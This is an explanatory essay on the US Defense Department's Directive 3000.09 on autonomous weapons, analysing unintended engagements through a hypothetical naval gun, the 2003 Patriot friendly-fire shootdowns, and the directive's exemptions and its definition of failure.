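# US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09: autonomous weapons and unintended engagements

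## What the directive governs and the kinds of error at issue

Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, is the US Department of Defense's policy on weapons that find, choose or attack targets with some independence from a human operator. It applies to guided missiles, defensive guns and armed drones, and covers them from design through testing to use in battle. One of its purposes is to make "unintended engagements" rarer and less harmful. The department uses this term for force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not mean to target.

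The directive has two main versions. Deputy Secretary of Defense Ashton Carter signed the first, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), which took effect on 21 November 2012. Deputy Secretary Kathleen Hicks approved the second, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced it on 25 January 2023. In May 2017, the department updated only office titles and references in the 2012 text, and these changes appear in the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2012).

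The policy sets conditions for autonomous weapons, mostly on their design, testing and approval. It does not ban weapons that fire without a human's approval, although news reports often say it does. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) corrects this point, stating that US policy does not prohibit the development or use of lethal autonomous weapons. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, the political scientist Michael Horowitz (2025) likewise complained that Pentagon officials and world leaders keep citing a requirement that doesn't exist.

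### An order inside one department

A directive is an order from the department's leaders to the department. Under the Pentagon's rulebook for such documents, the Department of War's *DOW Issuances Program* (2026), a directive sets policy, delegates authority and assigns responsibilities, and only the secretary or deputy secretary may approve one on a subject like this. (The department has used "Department of War" as a second name since September 2025.) The directive binds the armed services, the Joint Staff, the combatant commands and the defence agencies. Rules for the public or for other parts of government have to go into the Code of Federal Regulations, so the directive affects weapons manufacturers only indirectly, through what the department is willing to approve and buy.

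The directive is department policy, not statute, so for now the department's leaders can rewrite it without a vote in Congress. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) lists turning its requirements into law as an option for Congress. A substantive change goes through internal comment and legal review before it is signed. Department rules allot at least 160 working days for a full reissue once a draft exists, but leaders can order a faster schedule, and the secretary can set policy outside this process by memorandum. A president can also prompt a revision. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* recounts that a presidential memorandum in June 2026 gave the department 90 days to update the directive.

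Some autonomous weapons require approval from three senior officials, but both texts let the deputy secretary waive this senior review in cases of urgent military need. According to the Congressional Research Service, the secretary must notify the defence committees within 30 days of any change to the directive, and a provision in the defence act for fiscal year 2026 also requires notice of waivers. Neither law gives Congress a veto. Although the directive is not a statute, it still binds programme managers and officers.

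Both texts of the directive exclude cyber capabilities, unarmed drones, unguided munitions, munitions that an operator steers by hand (with a laser or a wire, for example), mines and unexploded ordnance. The 2023 text also explicitly excludes anything that is not a weapon system. The policy applies only within the department. Human Rights Watch (2023) pointed out that it does not cover the CIA, which has been active in armed drone operations, and that no government-wide policy governs autonomous weapons in policing or border control.

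The directive's exclusion of non-weapons may matter most for errors. A program that only recommends targets to a human crew probably falls outside the directive, even if the directive covers the missile the crew then fires. If the program recommends a school, the missile can meet every requirement in the directive and still hit the school. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) raises a similar concern, noting that in the war in Iran AI already automates or advises on steps before and after anyone aims a weapon. CSIS goes further and argues for treating the whole sequence from detection to strike as a weapon system.

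### Three kinds of weapon

The directive sorts weapons by who selects the target. A *semi-autonomous* weapon is intended to engage only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. The usual example is a "fire and forget" missile, which steers itself to a target that a person has picked. An *autonomous* weapon can, once someone activates it, select and engage targets with no further intervention. Israel's Harpy drone has been able to detect, attack and destroy enemy radar emitters since the early 1990s, and Just Security judges it "arguably" autonomous by the Pentagon's definition. An *operator-supervised* autonomous weapon (the 2012 text has "human-supervised") also selects its own targets, but its operator can stop an engagement before it does unacceptable damage. The company Anduril has marketed its Altius drones this way, with an "operator on the loop".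 Outside the Pentagon, people often call the three arrangements human in the loop, out of the loop and on the loop respectively.

A weapon's category depends on whether it selects its own targets and has little to do with its sophistication. An advanced missile that goes only where a person sent it is semi-autonomous, while a crude gun that picks its own targets is autonomous. The same weapon can also change category depending on its orders. In a 2023 interview cited by Just Security, Anduril's chief executive said that when an Altius drone identifies a potential target, the operator makes the final decision. If so, the Altius could operate as an autonomous weapon but is being used as a semi-autonomous one.

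The phrase "specific target groups" makes the line hard to draw. Under the 2023 text, a particular formation of enemy tanks is such a group, but a model of tank is not. The distinction becomes less clear once the tanks move. Just Security gives the example of a brigade that launches a drone swarm at a formation its scouts saw 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to seek cover. The definition doesn't settle whether the drones may then hunt for single tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation.

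Whether a person or the weapon selects the target matters in practice. A person can direct the weapon at a particular target, but a weapon that selects for itself has to be given a description, which can fit things that nobody had in mind when they wrote it.

### A gun and a rescue boat

Suppose a warship is passing through a strait where small boats full of explosives have attacked shipping. Its gun has a radar and a computer, and the written requirement is to fire on any boat approaching faster than 30 knots. The gun is autonomous because this requirement describes a class of target, and it is operator-supervised because a sailor at a screen can stop it. It would probably not need the senior review, because it defends a crewed ship against sudden attack. One afternoon the gun fires on a rescue boat. Why did this happen?

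The cause could be a hardware malfunction. Suppose the rescue boat is travelling at 18 knots, but a worn part in the radar produces a reading of 34. The program correctly determines that 34 is above the 30-knot threshold, and the gun fires.

The error could also be in the code. The boat is again doing 18 knots, which is about 33 kilometres an hour. The radar correctly reports 33 kilometres an hour, as designed, but the programmer forgot to convert the figure to knots before comparing it with 30.

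The error could also lie with the operator or the interface. Suppose the crew can adjust the speed threshold, and at the start of the watch the sailor typed 13 instead of the ordered 30. A boat at 18 knots is now over the limit. If the screen never displayed the number back to the sailor, its designers share the blame.

Now suppose the rescue boat is doing 36 knots because someone is drowning. The radar measures its speed correctly, and the program correctly finds that 36 is above the 30-knot threshold set in the order. The sailor was trained to stop the gun if it malfunctions, and it isn't malfunctioning, so it fires and hits the boat it aimed at. An investigator could examine the radar, every line of code and every keystroke without finding anything that departs from its requirement, because the fault is in the requirement. The captain wanted to stop attackers, and whoever wrote the rule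 used speed as a stand-in for attacking. This is a specification error, a mismatch between the written rule and what the people responsible wanted, which means the gun can follow the rule and still do something they didn't want.

In each of the other cases, something fails to meet a requirement: the radar misreports a speed, the code mishandles a unit, or the sailor enters the wrong number. An investigator can find the fault by comparing what each part or person did with the relevant requirement. This method cannot find a specification error, because the error is in the requirement used for the comparison.

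It is more useful to sort errors by what departed from what it should have matched than by whether a person was at fault, because the remedies differ. A human wrote the bad rule in the 36-knot case, but a human also forgot the unit conversion, and a human presumably skipped the radar's maintenance, so sorting by human fault would put nearly every error in one category. The navy can replace a radar, patch a program or retrain a sailor, but the gun will keep firing at fast rescue boats until someone changes the rule.

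These kinds of error can overlap. If the written requirements for the screen never called for it to display the threshold, the sailor's slip is partly due to a small specification error in the screen. Specification errors are not always the result of carelessness. Raising the threshold to 40 knots would protect the rescue boat, but also an attacker at 36. If any boat that broadcasts a rescue signal is exempt, attackers will start broadcasting one. There may be no short rule that identifies exactly the boats the captain would want to stop, in which case the task is to find the cases where the rule and the captain's wishes differ before the gun encounters them.

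### Verification and validation

Engineers distinguish *verification*, which is checking that a system meets its specification, from *validation*, which is checking that it does what its users need in its intended use.

To verify the gun, a test team might send remote-controlled boats towards it at 20, 29, 31 and 40 knots and check that it fires only at the faster two. This would reveal the coding error at once, because the gun would fire at the 20-knot boat, which is travelling at about 37 kilometres an hour. The test would reveal the radar fault if the part was already worn, but if it wears out six months later, only maintenance will find it. The sailor's slip is easy to miss if engineers who know the system well are at the console. The specification error could also go unnoticed, because the gun would fire at a boat travelling at 36 knots and the team would record a pass, however many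 times they repeated the test.

To validate the gun, the team instead tests it with an ordinary crew in traffic like that of a real strait, with ferries, fishing boats and a coastguard, and asks the captain after each decision whether it was the right one. If the gun selects a rescue boat moving at 36 knots as a target, the captain says no, and the gun should fail validation even though nothing in it is broken.

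Validation exposes the error only if the trial includes a fast, friendly boat. If the people who wrote the rule also design the trial, they may well overlook a case they missed when writing the rule.

Both texts of the directive require "rigorous hardware and software verification and validation", but neither glossary defines verification or validation, so the two could be conflated. For systems that use AI, the 2023 text calls for tests to "verify and validate that the AI is robust according to design requirements". Read literally, this measures both activities against the requirements, so a weapon with a bad requirement could pass both. However, both texts also require that weapons "function as anticipated in realistic operational environments", which seems much closer to validation, at least if it refers to what the weapon's users anticipate.

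Nobody aboard the warship wanted to sink a rescue boat, so all four shots are unintended engagements on any ordinary reading of the term. The directive requires that people be able to exercise judgment over the use of force, sets rules for testing, and requires senior review of some weapons. These measures might have prevented the shots. Which of the four errors does the directive cover, and through which of these measures?

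## The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The US Army's Patriot is a ground-based system that shoots down missiles and aircraft. A battery has a radar, a control station for the crew, and launchers. During the invasion of Iraq in March and April 2003, Patriot missiles destroyed two friendly jets and killed three airmen, and an American pilot fired on a Patriot radar that had locked on to the pilot's aircraft. Directive 3000.09 was issued nine years later, but the incidents are still a good test of its rules because British and American investigators published summaries of their findings on the causes.

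A Patriot's computer sorts whatever the radar picks up into classes, including aircraft, ballistic missiles and *anti-radiation missiles*, which home in on a radar's emissions. The engineering psychologist John Hawley explains in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that in semi-automatic mode the system won't fire until an operator authorises the shot, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it.

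According to a task force of the Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the secretary of defense, Patriot's role in Iraq was to stop short-range ballistic missiles. It had no assigned role against aircraft, though a battery could defend itself against anti-radiation missiles. A friendly jet was therefore in danger mainly if someone or the computer misidentified it as a missile.

### The Tornado

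Shortly before 3 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, a Royal Air Force Tornado was returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. The pilot had just begun to descend and was at about 18,000 feet when a Patriot missile hit the aircraft. The pilot and navigator died instantly.

The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the findings of an RAF board of inquiry into the shootdown. The Patriot crew were watching for ballistic missiles when their screen showed the symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. The battery sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) signal, which a friendly aircraft answers automatically, and got no reply. The crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired.

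The board's summary doesn't name the mode, but the battery was probably in semi-automatic. *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016) describes a mode that required human approval for each engagement, which fits the board's account of a crew making a decision. So a person approved the shot, but had mostly the computer's incorrect label to go on.

US Central Command, which ran the war, held its own investigation. The American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that investigators blamed a failure in the Tornado's IFF equipment. They found no negligence by the Patriot crew, who had followed existing procedures and the rules of engagement (the orders on when troops may fire). This should worry whoever wrote the rules, because a crew that obeyed them killed two allies.

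### Eight contributing causes

The RAF board listed eight contributory factors but did not sort them by type. The last column below sorts them by the four sources of error from the warship example: hardware, code, operators and their interface, and specification.

| Factor | What the board found | Source of error |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria for classifying anti-radiation missiles | The criteria were generic and "very broad", and the Tornado's descent met them | Specification |
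| Rules of engagement | The rules were too weak to stop a crew from firing on a misclassified friendly aircraft | Specification |
| Firing doctrine and training | Crews learned to engage early and trust the system, with little practice at spotting false alarms | Specification, acting through the operators |
| "Autonomous" operation of the battery | Its communications equipment was still in transit from the US, so the crew had a poor picture of the airspace | Missing hardware |
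| Patriot's IFF procedures | The battery had no codes loaded for one type of IFF | Operators and procedure |
| The Tornado's IFF | The equipment had a fault, probably a power failure, which the aircrew didn't know about | Hardware, with a poor cockpit warning |
| Air routes and airspace control | The return procedures took no account of where the Patriots were and where they could shoot | Specification |
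| Orders and instructions | Guidance for aircrew on flying without IFF was misleading | Specification |

The board used "autonomous" in the fourth row to mean that the battery was working on its own, with only a radio relay through a neighbouring battery to its headquarters. The directive uses the word in an unrelated sense.

Five of the eight factors look like specification errors, one is a clear hardware fault, and none is a coding error. The count of five stretches the term "specification error", since it includes rules of engagement and air routes, which instruct people and not the computer. If only the computer's instructions count, the classification criteria are the only specification error. They also matter most for the directive, because they are built into the weapon.

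Patriot recognised hostile missiles by their flight profile and other characteristics, including the lack of an IFF reply. Its criteria were broad because they were based on the many anti-radiation missiles available around the world. A Tornado descending towards its own base met these criteria, and the board reported no sign that the computer had applied them incorrectly. It concluded that the criteria should have been "much tauter" and based on the known threat from Iraq. Flight profile was a misleading proxy here, much as speed was in the case of the rescue boat at 36 knots.

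Broad criteria can be reasonable, because the Army may send a battery anywhere and a crew that misses a real anti-radiation missile may lose its radar or be killed. Criteria fitted tightly to Iraq's known weapons would have let through a missile that nobody knew Iraq had. The mistake seems to lie more in using generic criteria in airspace full of friendly jets than in choosing them originally.

The criteria also treated a failure to answer IFF queries as a sign of hostility, though an aircraft can fail to answer for other reasons. The board found no firm evidence that the Tornado had answered any IFF query during the mission. Its encrypted IFF, called Mode 4, had passed a ground check before the engines started. All coalition aircraft also used an unencrypted form, Mode 1, but the battery didn't have the Mode 1 codes.

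According to the board, a working Mode 4 reply would have prevented the shot. A short delay probably would have too, because the Tornado's changing flight path would have led the system to reclassify it. Which failure is treated as the main cause depends partly on who is judging. The American statement pointed to the British transponder, while the British board listed the American criteria first. Scharre thinks the misidentification itself may not have been preventable, and blames the IFF failure and the operators' trust in the machine. The board's finding on the criteria is a reason to doubt that the misidentification was unavoidable, since someone could have narrowed the criteria before the war.

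### The F-16

On 24 March, about 30 miles south of Najaf, a Patriot radar locked on to a US Air Force F-16. The pilot fired an anti-radiation missile and damaged the radar, a Central Command spokesman said in Fox News' *F-16 Fires on Patriot Missile Battery*. Nobody was hurt. Coyle, a former Pentagon testing chief, said in the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing* that the pilot probably knew a ground-based missile radar was tracking the jet but may not have known it was American.

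Much less is public about what happened at the battery in this incident, including how the computer had classified the F-16 and how long anyone had to react. The Defense Science Board gave the incident one sentence in its unclassified summary. The only account of the battery's operating mode comes from a minor source, StrategyPage's *Air Defense* (2003), which reported that the crew had taken cover from Iraqi mortar fire and left the radar and launcher on automatic. If so, nobody may have been at the screen to notice if the computer had misclassified the aircraft. There is too little evidence to determine what caused the error.

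The incident suggests that the two shootdowns were the visible part of a larger problem. Trench Art's *In 2003, a U.S. Air Force F-16 and a U.S. Army Missile* quotes the historian Lambeth as saying that more than a few allied aircrews whose planes Patriot radars had locked onto dropped chaff (strips that confuse radar), manoeuvred hard and called the airborne control planes to get the Patriot to break its lock.

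### The F/A-18

After the Tornado shootdown, commanders wanted a second check before any Patriot fired. To allow for this, Hawley writes, batteries stayed in automatic mode but kept their launchers on standby, so no missile could launch until someone brought a launcher to "ready".

On 2 April, Lieutenant Nathan White passed near Karbala in central Iraq while flying a US Navy F/A-18C back to the carrier Kitty Hawk. UPI (2003) reported that White had named American Patriots as a top concern in his last e-mail home. According to Central Command's account of the shootdown, reported in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), one battery reported an incoming missile and the command centre accepted the report. Seconds later a second battery, nearer the front, also reported a missile and decided that the missile was aimed at it. Each report made the operators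 "increasingly confident" in the others.

The command centre ordered the second battery to launch status, and two interceptors launched. According to NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, investigators found that soldiers had violated the procedures for obtaining launch status, but the public summary gave no details. White saw the launches and tried to evade the missiles. They destroyed his jet in under ten seconds, and he died.

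According to Hawley, the tactical director at the command post gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only to prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode against ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired as soon as it was ready. The director either didn't know this or forgot it under pressure. No published figure gives the exact time available. For Iraq's shortest-range missiles, crews had roughly 90 seconds to detect and engage, according to an Army report described in the Arms Control Association's *Army Report Details Patriot Record in Iraq War*.

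The published accounts disagree about what the radar had picked up. According to Central Command, both batteries mistook White's jet for a missile. According to Hawley, electromagnetic interference between radars created a false track, the interceptor flew towards a missile that didn't exist, and its seeker then found the F/A-18 nearby. Both kinds of error occurred that spring. In *PATRIOT = H.A.L.?* (2004), Robert Riggs, a television reporter embedded with a Patriot battery, recalls some false tracks and others in which the system had labelled friendly aircraft as ballistic missiles.

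Hawley's version is somewhat more convincing because, unlike Central Command's summary, it explains how a jet could end up in the place of a much faster ballistic missile. The Army also reported that interference could have contributed. But in 2016 Scharre still described the interceptor's path to the jet as unexplained.

In either account, the agreement between the two batteries was weaker evidence than it seemed. Both used the same kind of radar in the same cluttered environment, so whatever misled one could easily mislead the other.

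In terms of the four sources, the false track (if there was one) came from hardware working in conditions it handled badly, and the order to go to "ready" was an operator's mistake that the interface and training did little to prevent. The procedure that commanders adopted as a precaution after the first shootdown also contained a specification error. They wanted a pause in which a person would judge whether to shoot, but the procedure provided one only as long as everybody remembered that "ready" meant "fire", and so it helped to cause the second shootdown.

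### Operators who trusted the system

Patriot did well against its intended targets. The Defense Science Board counted nine engagements of Iraqi ballistic missiles and judged eight successful and the ninth probably successful. The two friendly jets bring the total to eleven engagements, 18 percent of them against friendly aircraft. Scharre notes that Army investigators called that rate "unacceptable".

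The board's task force identified three shortfalls. Mode 4 IFF had performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises, and the task force was "puzzled" that nobody had ever found the resolve to fix it. Air defence systems also failed to share what they detected, so a battery "can be very much alone". And Patriot's operating philosophy, displays and software were poorly suited to the war. The system was largely automatic and the Army had trained operators to trust the software, which made sense for heavy missile attacks, but in Iraq the crews faced nine enemy missiles and about 41,000 friendly flights. The task force wanted operators to have more control.

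The third shortfall is a failure of validation. The software could meet its specification and still be wrong for airspace crowded with friendly aircraft. Hawley, who has worked on Patriot for more than 35 years, much of it for the Army, traces the mismatch to the origins of the automatic mode. Engineers adapted its engagement logic from Safeguard, an early 1970s system designed to intercept nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where speed mattered more than caution and there was little chance of hitting a friendly aircraft. Patriot operates at much lower altitudes, among airliners, bombers and fighters.

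When Patriot entered service in 1984, the Army's guidance advised crews not to use the automatic mode. During the 1991 Gulf War, Iraqi ballistic missiles arrived too fast for people to manage each engagement by hand, so crews switched to automatic, and the Army was pleased with the results. Hawley warned against relying on the mode in an unpublished 1992 paper. Twelve years later, a technical specialist who had helped investigate the shootdowns told him that the paper had "predicted everything that happened". In between, the Army had reduced Patriot crews' experience and training.

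Crews also knew little about what the software was looking for. The U.S. Army's internal information paper *Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2003) described general knowledge of the settings loaded into Patriot, and of their effect on the air battle, as minimal. It also found that Patriot sites across the region hadn't told each other about the anomalies they were seeing. An operator who doesn't know how broad the definition of an anti-radiation missile is has no particular reason to suspect that a descending jet like the Tornado could fit it.

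Hawley concludes that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated, even if someone is sitting at the controls. He doubts that training alone can solve this, because people are bad at watching a screen for long periods when nothing happens. The general who asked for Hawley's help described the problem as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Experiments on over-reliance on automation support Hawley's view.

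The Army added oversight of engagement decisions, taught trainees to question the computer's classifications, and rehearsed situations like those of 2003. Yet Hawley wrote in 2017 that similar incidents still occurred in operational tests of Patriot software, especially when events departed from the script. Tests can sample only some of the situations a weapon will meet, but the Patriot tests had found the problem, and the Army had gone on using the system.

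More human control doesn't guarantee a better result either. In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired two missiles at two US Navy Super Hornets over the Red Sea and hit one, whose crew ejected. According to Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), investigators found that the captain had low situational awareness and that the ship's information centre couldn't help the captain regain it.

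### Why most alarms can be false

A Patriot crew's trust in a missile symbol should have depended on both the accuracy of the software and the numbers of friendly aircraft and enemy missiles in the sky.

Let F be the number of friendly flights and M the number of enemy missiles. Let f be the chance that the system labels a friendly flight as a missile, and d the chance that it correctly labels an enemy missile. The system then produces F × f false alarms and M × d true ones, so the share of alarms that are false is

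F × f / (F × f + M × d).

The first two numbers are known approximately. Wathen, in *The Miracle of Operation Iraqi Freedom Airspace Management*, counts 41,404 flights in 720 hours, and the Defense Science Board gives 41,000 flights and nine engaged missiles. The table uses the board's figures and assumes that the system catches every enemy missile (d = 1) and that each friendly flight gives it one chance to make an error. The error rates in the first column are also assumed, because no public source gives the real rate.

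| Assumed error rate per friendly flight | False alarms | True alarms | Share of alarms that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 410 | 9 | 98% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 41 | 9 | 82% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 4.1 | 9 | 31% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.41 | 9 | 4% |

If the software mistakes 1 in 1,000 friendly flights for threats, four out of five alarms are false. Most alarms are false at any error rate above 9 in 41,000, or about 1 in 4,600.

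In the kind of war its designers built it for, the same software might track 100 enemy missiles and 100 friendly flights. With the same error rate of 1 in 1,000, it would produce 100 true alarms and, on average, 0.1 false ones. A crew that trusted it completely would almost always be right. Because the software is the same in both cases, inspecting it would not reveal this difference in how reliable its alarms are.

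The error rate can also be split into two factors. If 1 friendly flight in 50 at some point fits the profile of a missile, 1 in 100 has a dead IFF, and the two are independent, then 1 flight in 5,000 triggers a false alarm. That makes about eight false alarms, nearly as many as the true ones. Tightening the criteria so that only 1 flight in 500 fits them would reduce the expected number to below one, as would making IFF ten times more reliable. On these assumptions, the British complaint about the criteria and the American complaint about the transponder each concern one of the two probabilities that are multiplied to give the false alarm rate.

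Two shootdowns in 41,000 flights is about 1 in 20,000, but this rate leaves out the errors that people caught before a shot was fired. A single flight could also pass several of the 60 or so Patriot units and appear on each radar many times. The Defense Science Board estimated that Patriots had millions of possible observations of friendly aircraft, so even a tiny error rate per observation could produce a shootdown. Enemy missiles also have to be counted separately for each type of alarm. Neither the board's summary nor the British one mentions Iraq firing any anti-radiation missiles. If it fired none, every anti-radiation alarm was false, no matter how good the software was.

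### Patriot and the directive

These events may well have influenced Directive 3000.09, but the public evidence doesn't prove it. Paul Scharre led the working group that drafted the 2012 text, according to the introduction to Scharre's *NOTEWORTHY* (2023). Scharre later used the Patriot shootdowns as a leading example of how autonomous weapons could go wrong, and wrote the preface to Hawley's paper. But Scharre doesn't say, when describing the shootdowns, that they prompted the policy. The 2012 text lists eight references, all Pentagon directives and similar documents, and none is a Patriot inquiry.

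Some of the directive's requirements seem to respond to the 2003 shootdowns. The 2012 text calls for interfaces that give operators feedback on the system's status and clear procedures for switching functions on and off, which the tactical director who said "ready" needed. Other parts of the directive have older origins. Hawley points to a law of the late 1980s that barred certain strategic missile defences from firing except "by affirmative human decision at an appropriate level of authority". Hawley says a similar requirement of "positive human control" had applied to systems like Patriot for about 20 years, with little effect on how the Army developed or used them.

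A new Patriot-type weapon probably wouldn't need the senior review if it operated in semi-automatic mode. An operator approves each target in that mode, which makes it a semi-autonomous weapon, and the 2012 text exempts those. The battery that shot down the Tornado would therefore not have needed review, assuming Scharre is right that it was in semi-automatic mode.

In automatic mode, the Patriot is a supervised autonomous weapon, and whether the directive requires a review depends on what it is defending. The 2012 text exempts such weapons when they protect crewed installations or platforms against sudden or massed attacks, provided that they don't select people as targets. A Patriot guarding an air base against ballistic missiles easily meets these conditions. The battery that fired at the F/A-18 was protecting the 3rd Infantry Division as it drove north towards Baghdad, which is harder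 to describe as "static defense of manned installations". A strict reader could require a review for that use, although a more lenient one could reply that the battery itself was stationary and was also defending its own crew. Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2023 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2023) describes the 2023 text as revising the policy without radically changing it. The exemption remains in that text, so the answer is probably the same under both versions.

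A review might not have caught the Tornado error. Senior officials approve a weapon before formal development and again before fielding, but the British board complained that the criteria didn't suit Iraq in 2003, nineteen years after Patriot entered service. Officials in 1984 could hardly have predicted what an Iraqi missile would look like in 2003, but they could have asked who would adjust the criteria for each new war and whether crews would understand them.

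Weapons exempt from the review must still meet the directive's rules on design, training and testing, which aim to minimise "failures" that could lead to unintended engagements. The Tornado's transponder was not working, which is a failure in the ordinary sense. The Patriot's computer correctly applied criteria that were too broad, and whether that is also a failure depends on how the directive defines the word.

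## The 2012 directive and its definition of failure

The definition dates from the 2012 directive, which Ashton Carter signed. In *The Moral Dimension of AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Carter (2022) recalled imagining the morning after an American airstrike killed innocent bystanders. Reporters would ask who was responsible, and Carter would have to reply that it was tragic, but "the machine did it". Carter thought people would rightly find this answer immoral. Carter was writing ten years later and may not have remembered exactly, since the same essay suggests that the policy ruled out truly autonomous lethal weapons, and the directive does not.

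Officials who spoke at the time made the policy sound more routine. In Industrial Robot's *DoD issues new directive on use of autonomous drones* (2013), David Ochmanek, a deputy assistant secretary, described it as "for once, out ahead of events" and said that no programme then under way would create an autonomous weapon. Drafting took 18 months, and Scharre's working group had help from the Joint Staff, the acquisition office, the general counsel, the armed services and the research community. Human Rights Watch had called for a ban on such weapons two days before Carter signed the directive. Ochmanek denied any connection, and the long drafting makes his denial credible. In Breaking Defense's *Updated autonomous weapons rules coming for the Pentagon* (2022), Michael Horowitz, whose Pentagon office was then revising the directive, called it the first published national policy on autonomous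 weapons.

Ochmanek also said that the policy wasn't meant to discourage autonomous weapons. Anyone who wanted to build one would have to show that the hardware and software had passed rigorous tests. That summer, the Defense Science Board had urged the Pentagon to use autonomy "more aggressively", according to a note by the Federation of American Scientists.

Another official involved in the drafting gave the example of two cars on a road, one carrying an ally and the other an enemy. The official said a machine would have to process an enormous amount of data to decide which to attack, and "we don't want to build a robot for that". Specification errors are most likely in cases like this, because nobody can write down a good rule for telling the cars apart. The directive would still allow a weapon for such cases if senior officials approved it.

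The 2012 text has four pages of policy, followed by enclosures on testing, the senior review and each office's duties, and a glossary. Its design rules apply to every weapon it covers. One requires a weapon to stop or prompt an operator for more input if it can't complete an engagement within the time its commander and operator intended. Three categories of weapon need only the ordinary approvals for buying weapons. Any other weapon also needs the senior review, in which the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for acquisition and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve it. Commanders need the same approval to modify or use a weapon in a way that takes it outside the three categories.

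This arrangement confused people. Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2012 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2013) treated the three categories as the limit of what was allowed and senior approval as a waiver. On that reading, the directive was "in effect a moratorium" on fully autonomous weapons. The review also took the directive's ten-year expiry date as a sign that the restraint was temporary. According to Lawfare, all Pentagon directives have a limited life, and even people inside the department were unsure what the extra review was for. Scharre said in C4ISRNET's *When should the Pentagon update its rules on autonomous weapons* (2019) that the directive sets out a process for reviewing weapons but leaves the overarching policy question unanswered.

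### Weapons that need no senior review

Semi-autonomous weapons may use any kind of force, lethal or not. Under the directive's glossary, the machine can find, track and identify possible targets, point them out to the operator, rank the selected ones, time the shot and steer the missile in its final approach, as long as a person keeps control of which targets to engage. In a talk published as Carnegie Council's *Army of None* (2018), Scharre gave the example of the Long Range Anti-Ship Missile. A person chooses an enemy ship, perhaps from satellite images, and the missile finds its own way around any threats it meets.

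Fire-and-forget missiles also count as semi-autonomous, although nobody controls them after launch. When the missile's seeker switches on, it can home in on anything in its "acquisition basket", the area it can search. The missile qualifies if the crew's tactics maximize the chance that the basket contains only targets they selected. Its classification therefore depends partly on how people use it. If a ferry drifts into the basket, the missile may hit it and still count as semi-autonomous.

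The exemption for supervised weapons that defend crewed bases or platforms against sudden or massed attacks covers more than the Patriot. Human Rights Watch gives as examples the Phalanx, a gun that defends US Navy ships against missiles, and Israel's Iron Dome. Scharre said in Metis' *What degree of human involvement should there be* (2021) that at least thirty countries had supervised defences like these. People usually decide what a Phalanx shoots at, but in wartime the crew can switch it to a mode in which it fires on anything with certain altitudes, speeds and radar signatures. These are written criteria for a class of target, like the 30-knot rule for the warship's gun.

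The exemption's bar on selecting humans as targets does not protect people inside a targeted object. Scharre (2023), in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*, lists aircraft and vehicles among the objects that such weapons may target, and these often have people inside. The gun in the strait aims at boats, so the bar would not protect the rescue crew. Scharre also explains that the 2012 text required people at the site so that someone could shut down a malfunctioning weapon by hand.

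An autonomous weapon without a supervisor may use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, for example by jamming a radar. The directive permits only "some forms of electronic attack", presumably because its glossary defines electronic attack to include anti-radiation weapons, and an anti-radiation missile can kill people beside the radar.

These limits give some protection against bad criteria, although that isn't their stated purpose. Few things look like an incoming rocket, so a rule that identifies one is fairly easy to write. A jammer that picks the wrong radar doesn't kill anyone directly. Similarly, Human Rights Watch was less worried about supervised defences because they follow pre-programmed steps in a "structured environment". That description did not fit the crowded airspace over Iraq in 2003 well.

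### When a drone loses its link

A remotely operated drone depends on its communications link, which an enemy can jam. In the Carnegie Council talk, Scharre said that the US had acknowledged Russian jamming of its drones in Syria. He described how programmers could have a drone that has lost its link return home, keep taking pictures, attack targets that a person had already programmed in, or attack new ones it finds, such as a mobile missile launcher in North Korea.

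Under the 2012 text, if communications fail or degrade, a semi-autonomous weapon on an unmanned platform must not select and engage any target that an authorised operator hadn't already selected. The drone may return or attack a target that a person chose earlier, but it may not choose a launcher to attack on its own. Without this rule, an enemy could in effect turn a semi-autonomous drone into an autonomous one by jamming it. A military service can still propose a drone that hunts for launchers while jammed, but the proposal must go through the senior review.

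The lost-communications rule controls who selects the target but doesn't require a check that the selection is still a good one. Suppose an operator selects a truck full of rockets, the link to the drone drops, and ten minutes later the driver parks beside a clinic. The operator would now call off the attack but can't reach the drone, and the rule allows the attack to go ahead. The separate rule on timing would help only if the commander had intended the attack to finish in less than ten minutes and the designers had given the drone a way to enforce that limit.

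### What counts as a failure

The directive's glossary defines failure as an "actual or perceived degradation or loss of intended functionality" or an "inability of the system to perform as intended or designed". Some of the possible causes it lists involve people, such as human error and poor interaction with the machine. Others are technical, such as malfunctions, coding errors and degraded communications. Many are enemy actions, including cyberattacks, infiltration of the supply chain, jamming, spoofing (sending false signals), decoys and other countermeasures. The last is "unanticipated situations on the battlefield". The list is explicitly incomplete, and it doesn't mention wrong requirements.

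Whether the gun failed under this definition depends on how the phrase "as intended or designed" is read. The gun fired on a boat travelling above 30 knots, as engineers had designed it to, but the captain intended it to stop attackers and it hit a rescue boat. It failed if performing "as intended" is a separate test, but not if "intended or designed" is a single idea, like "null and void". The definition also doesn't specify whose intention matters, and the designers, the sailor and the captain may each have had a different one.

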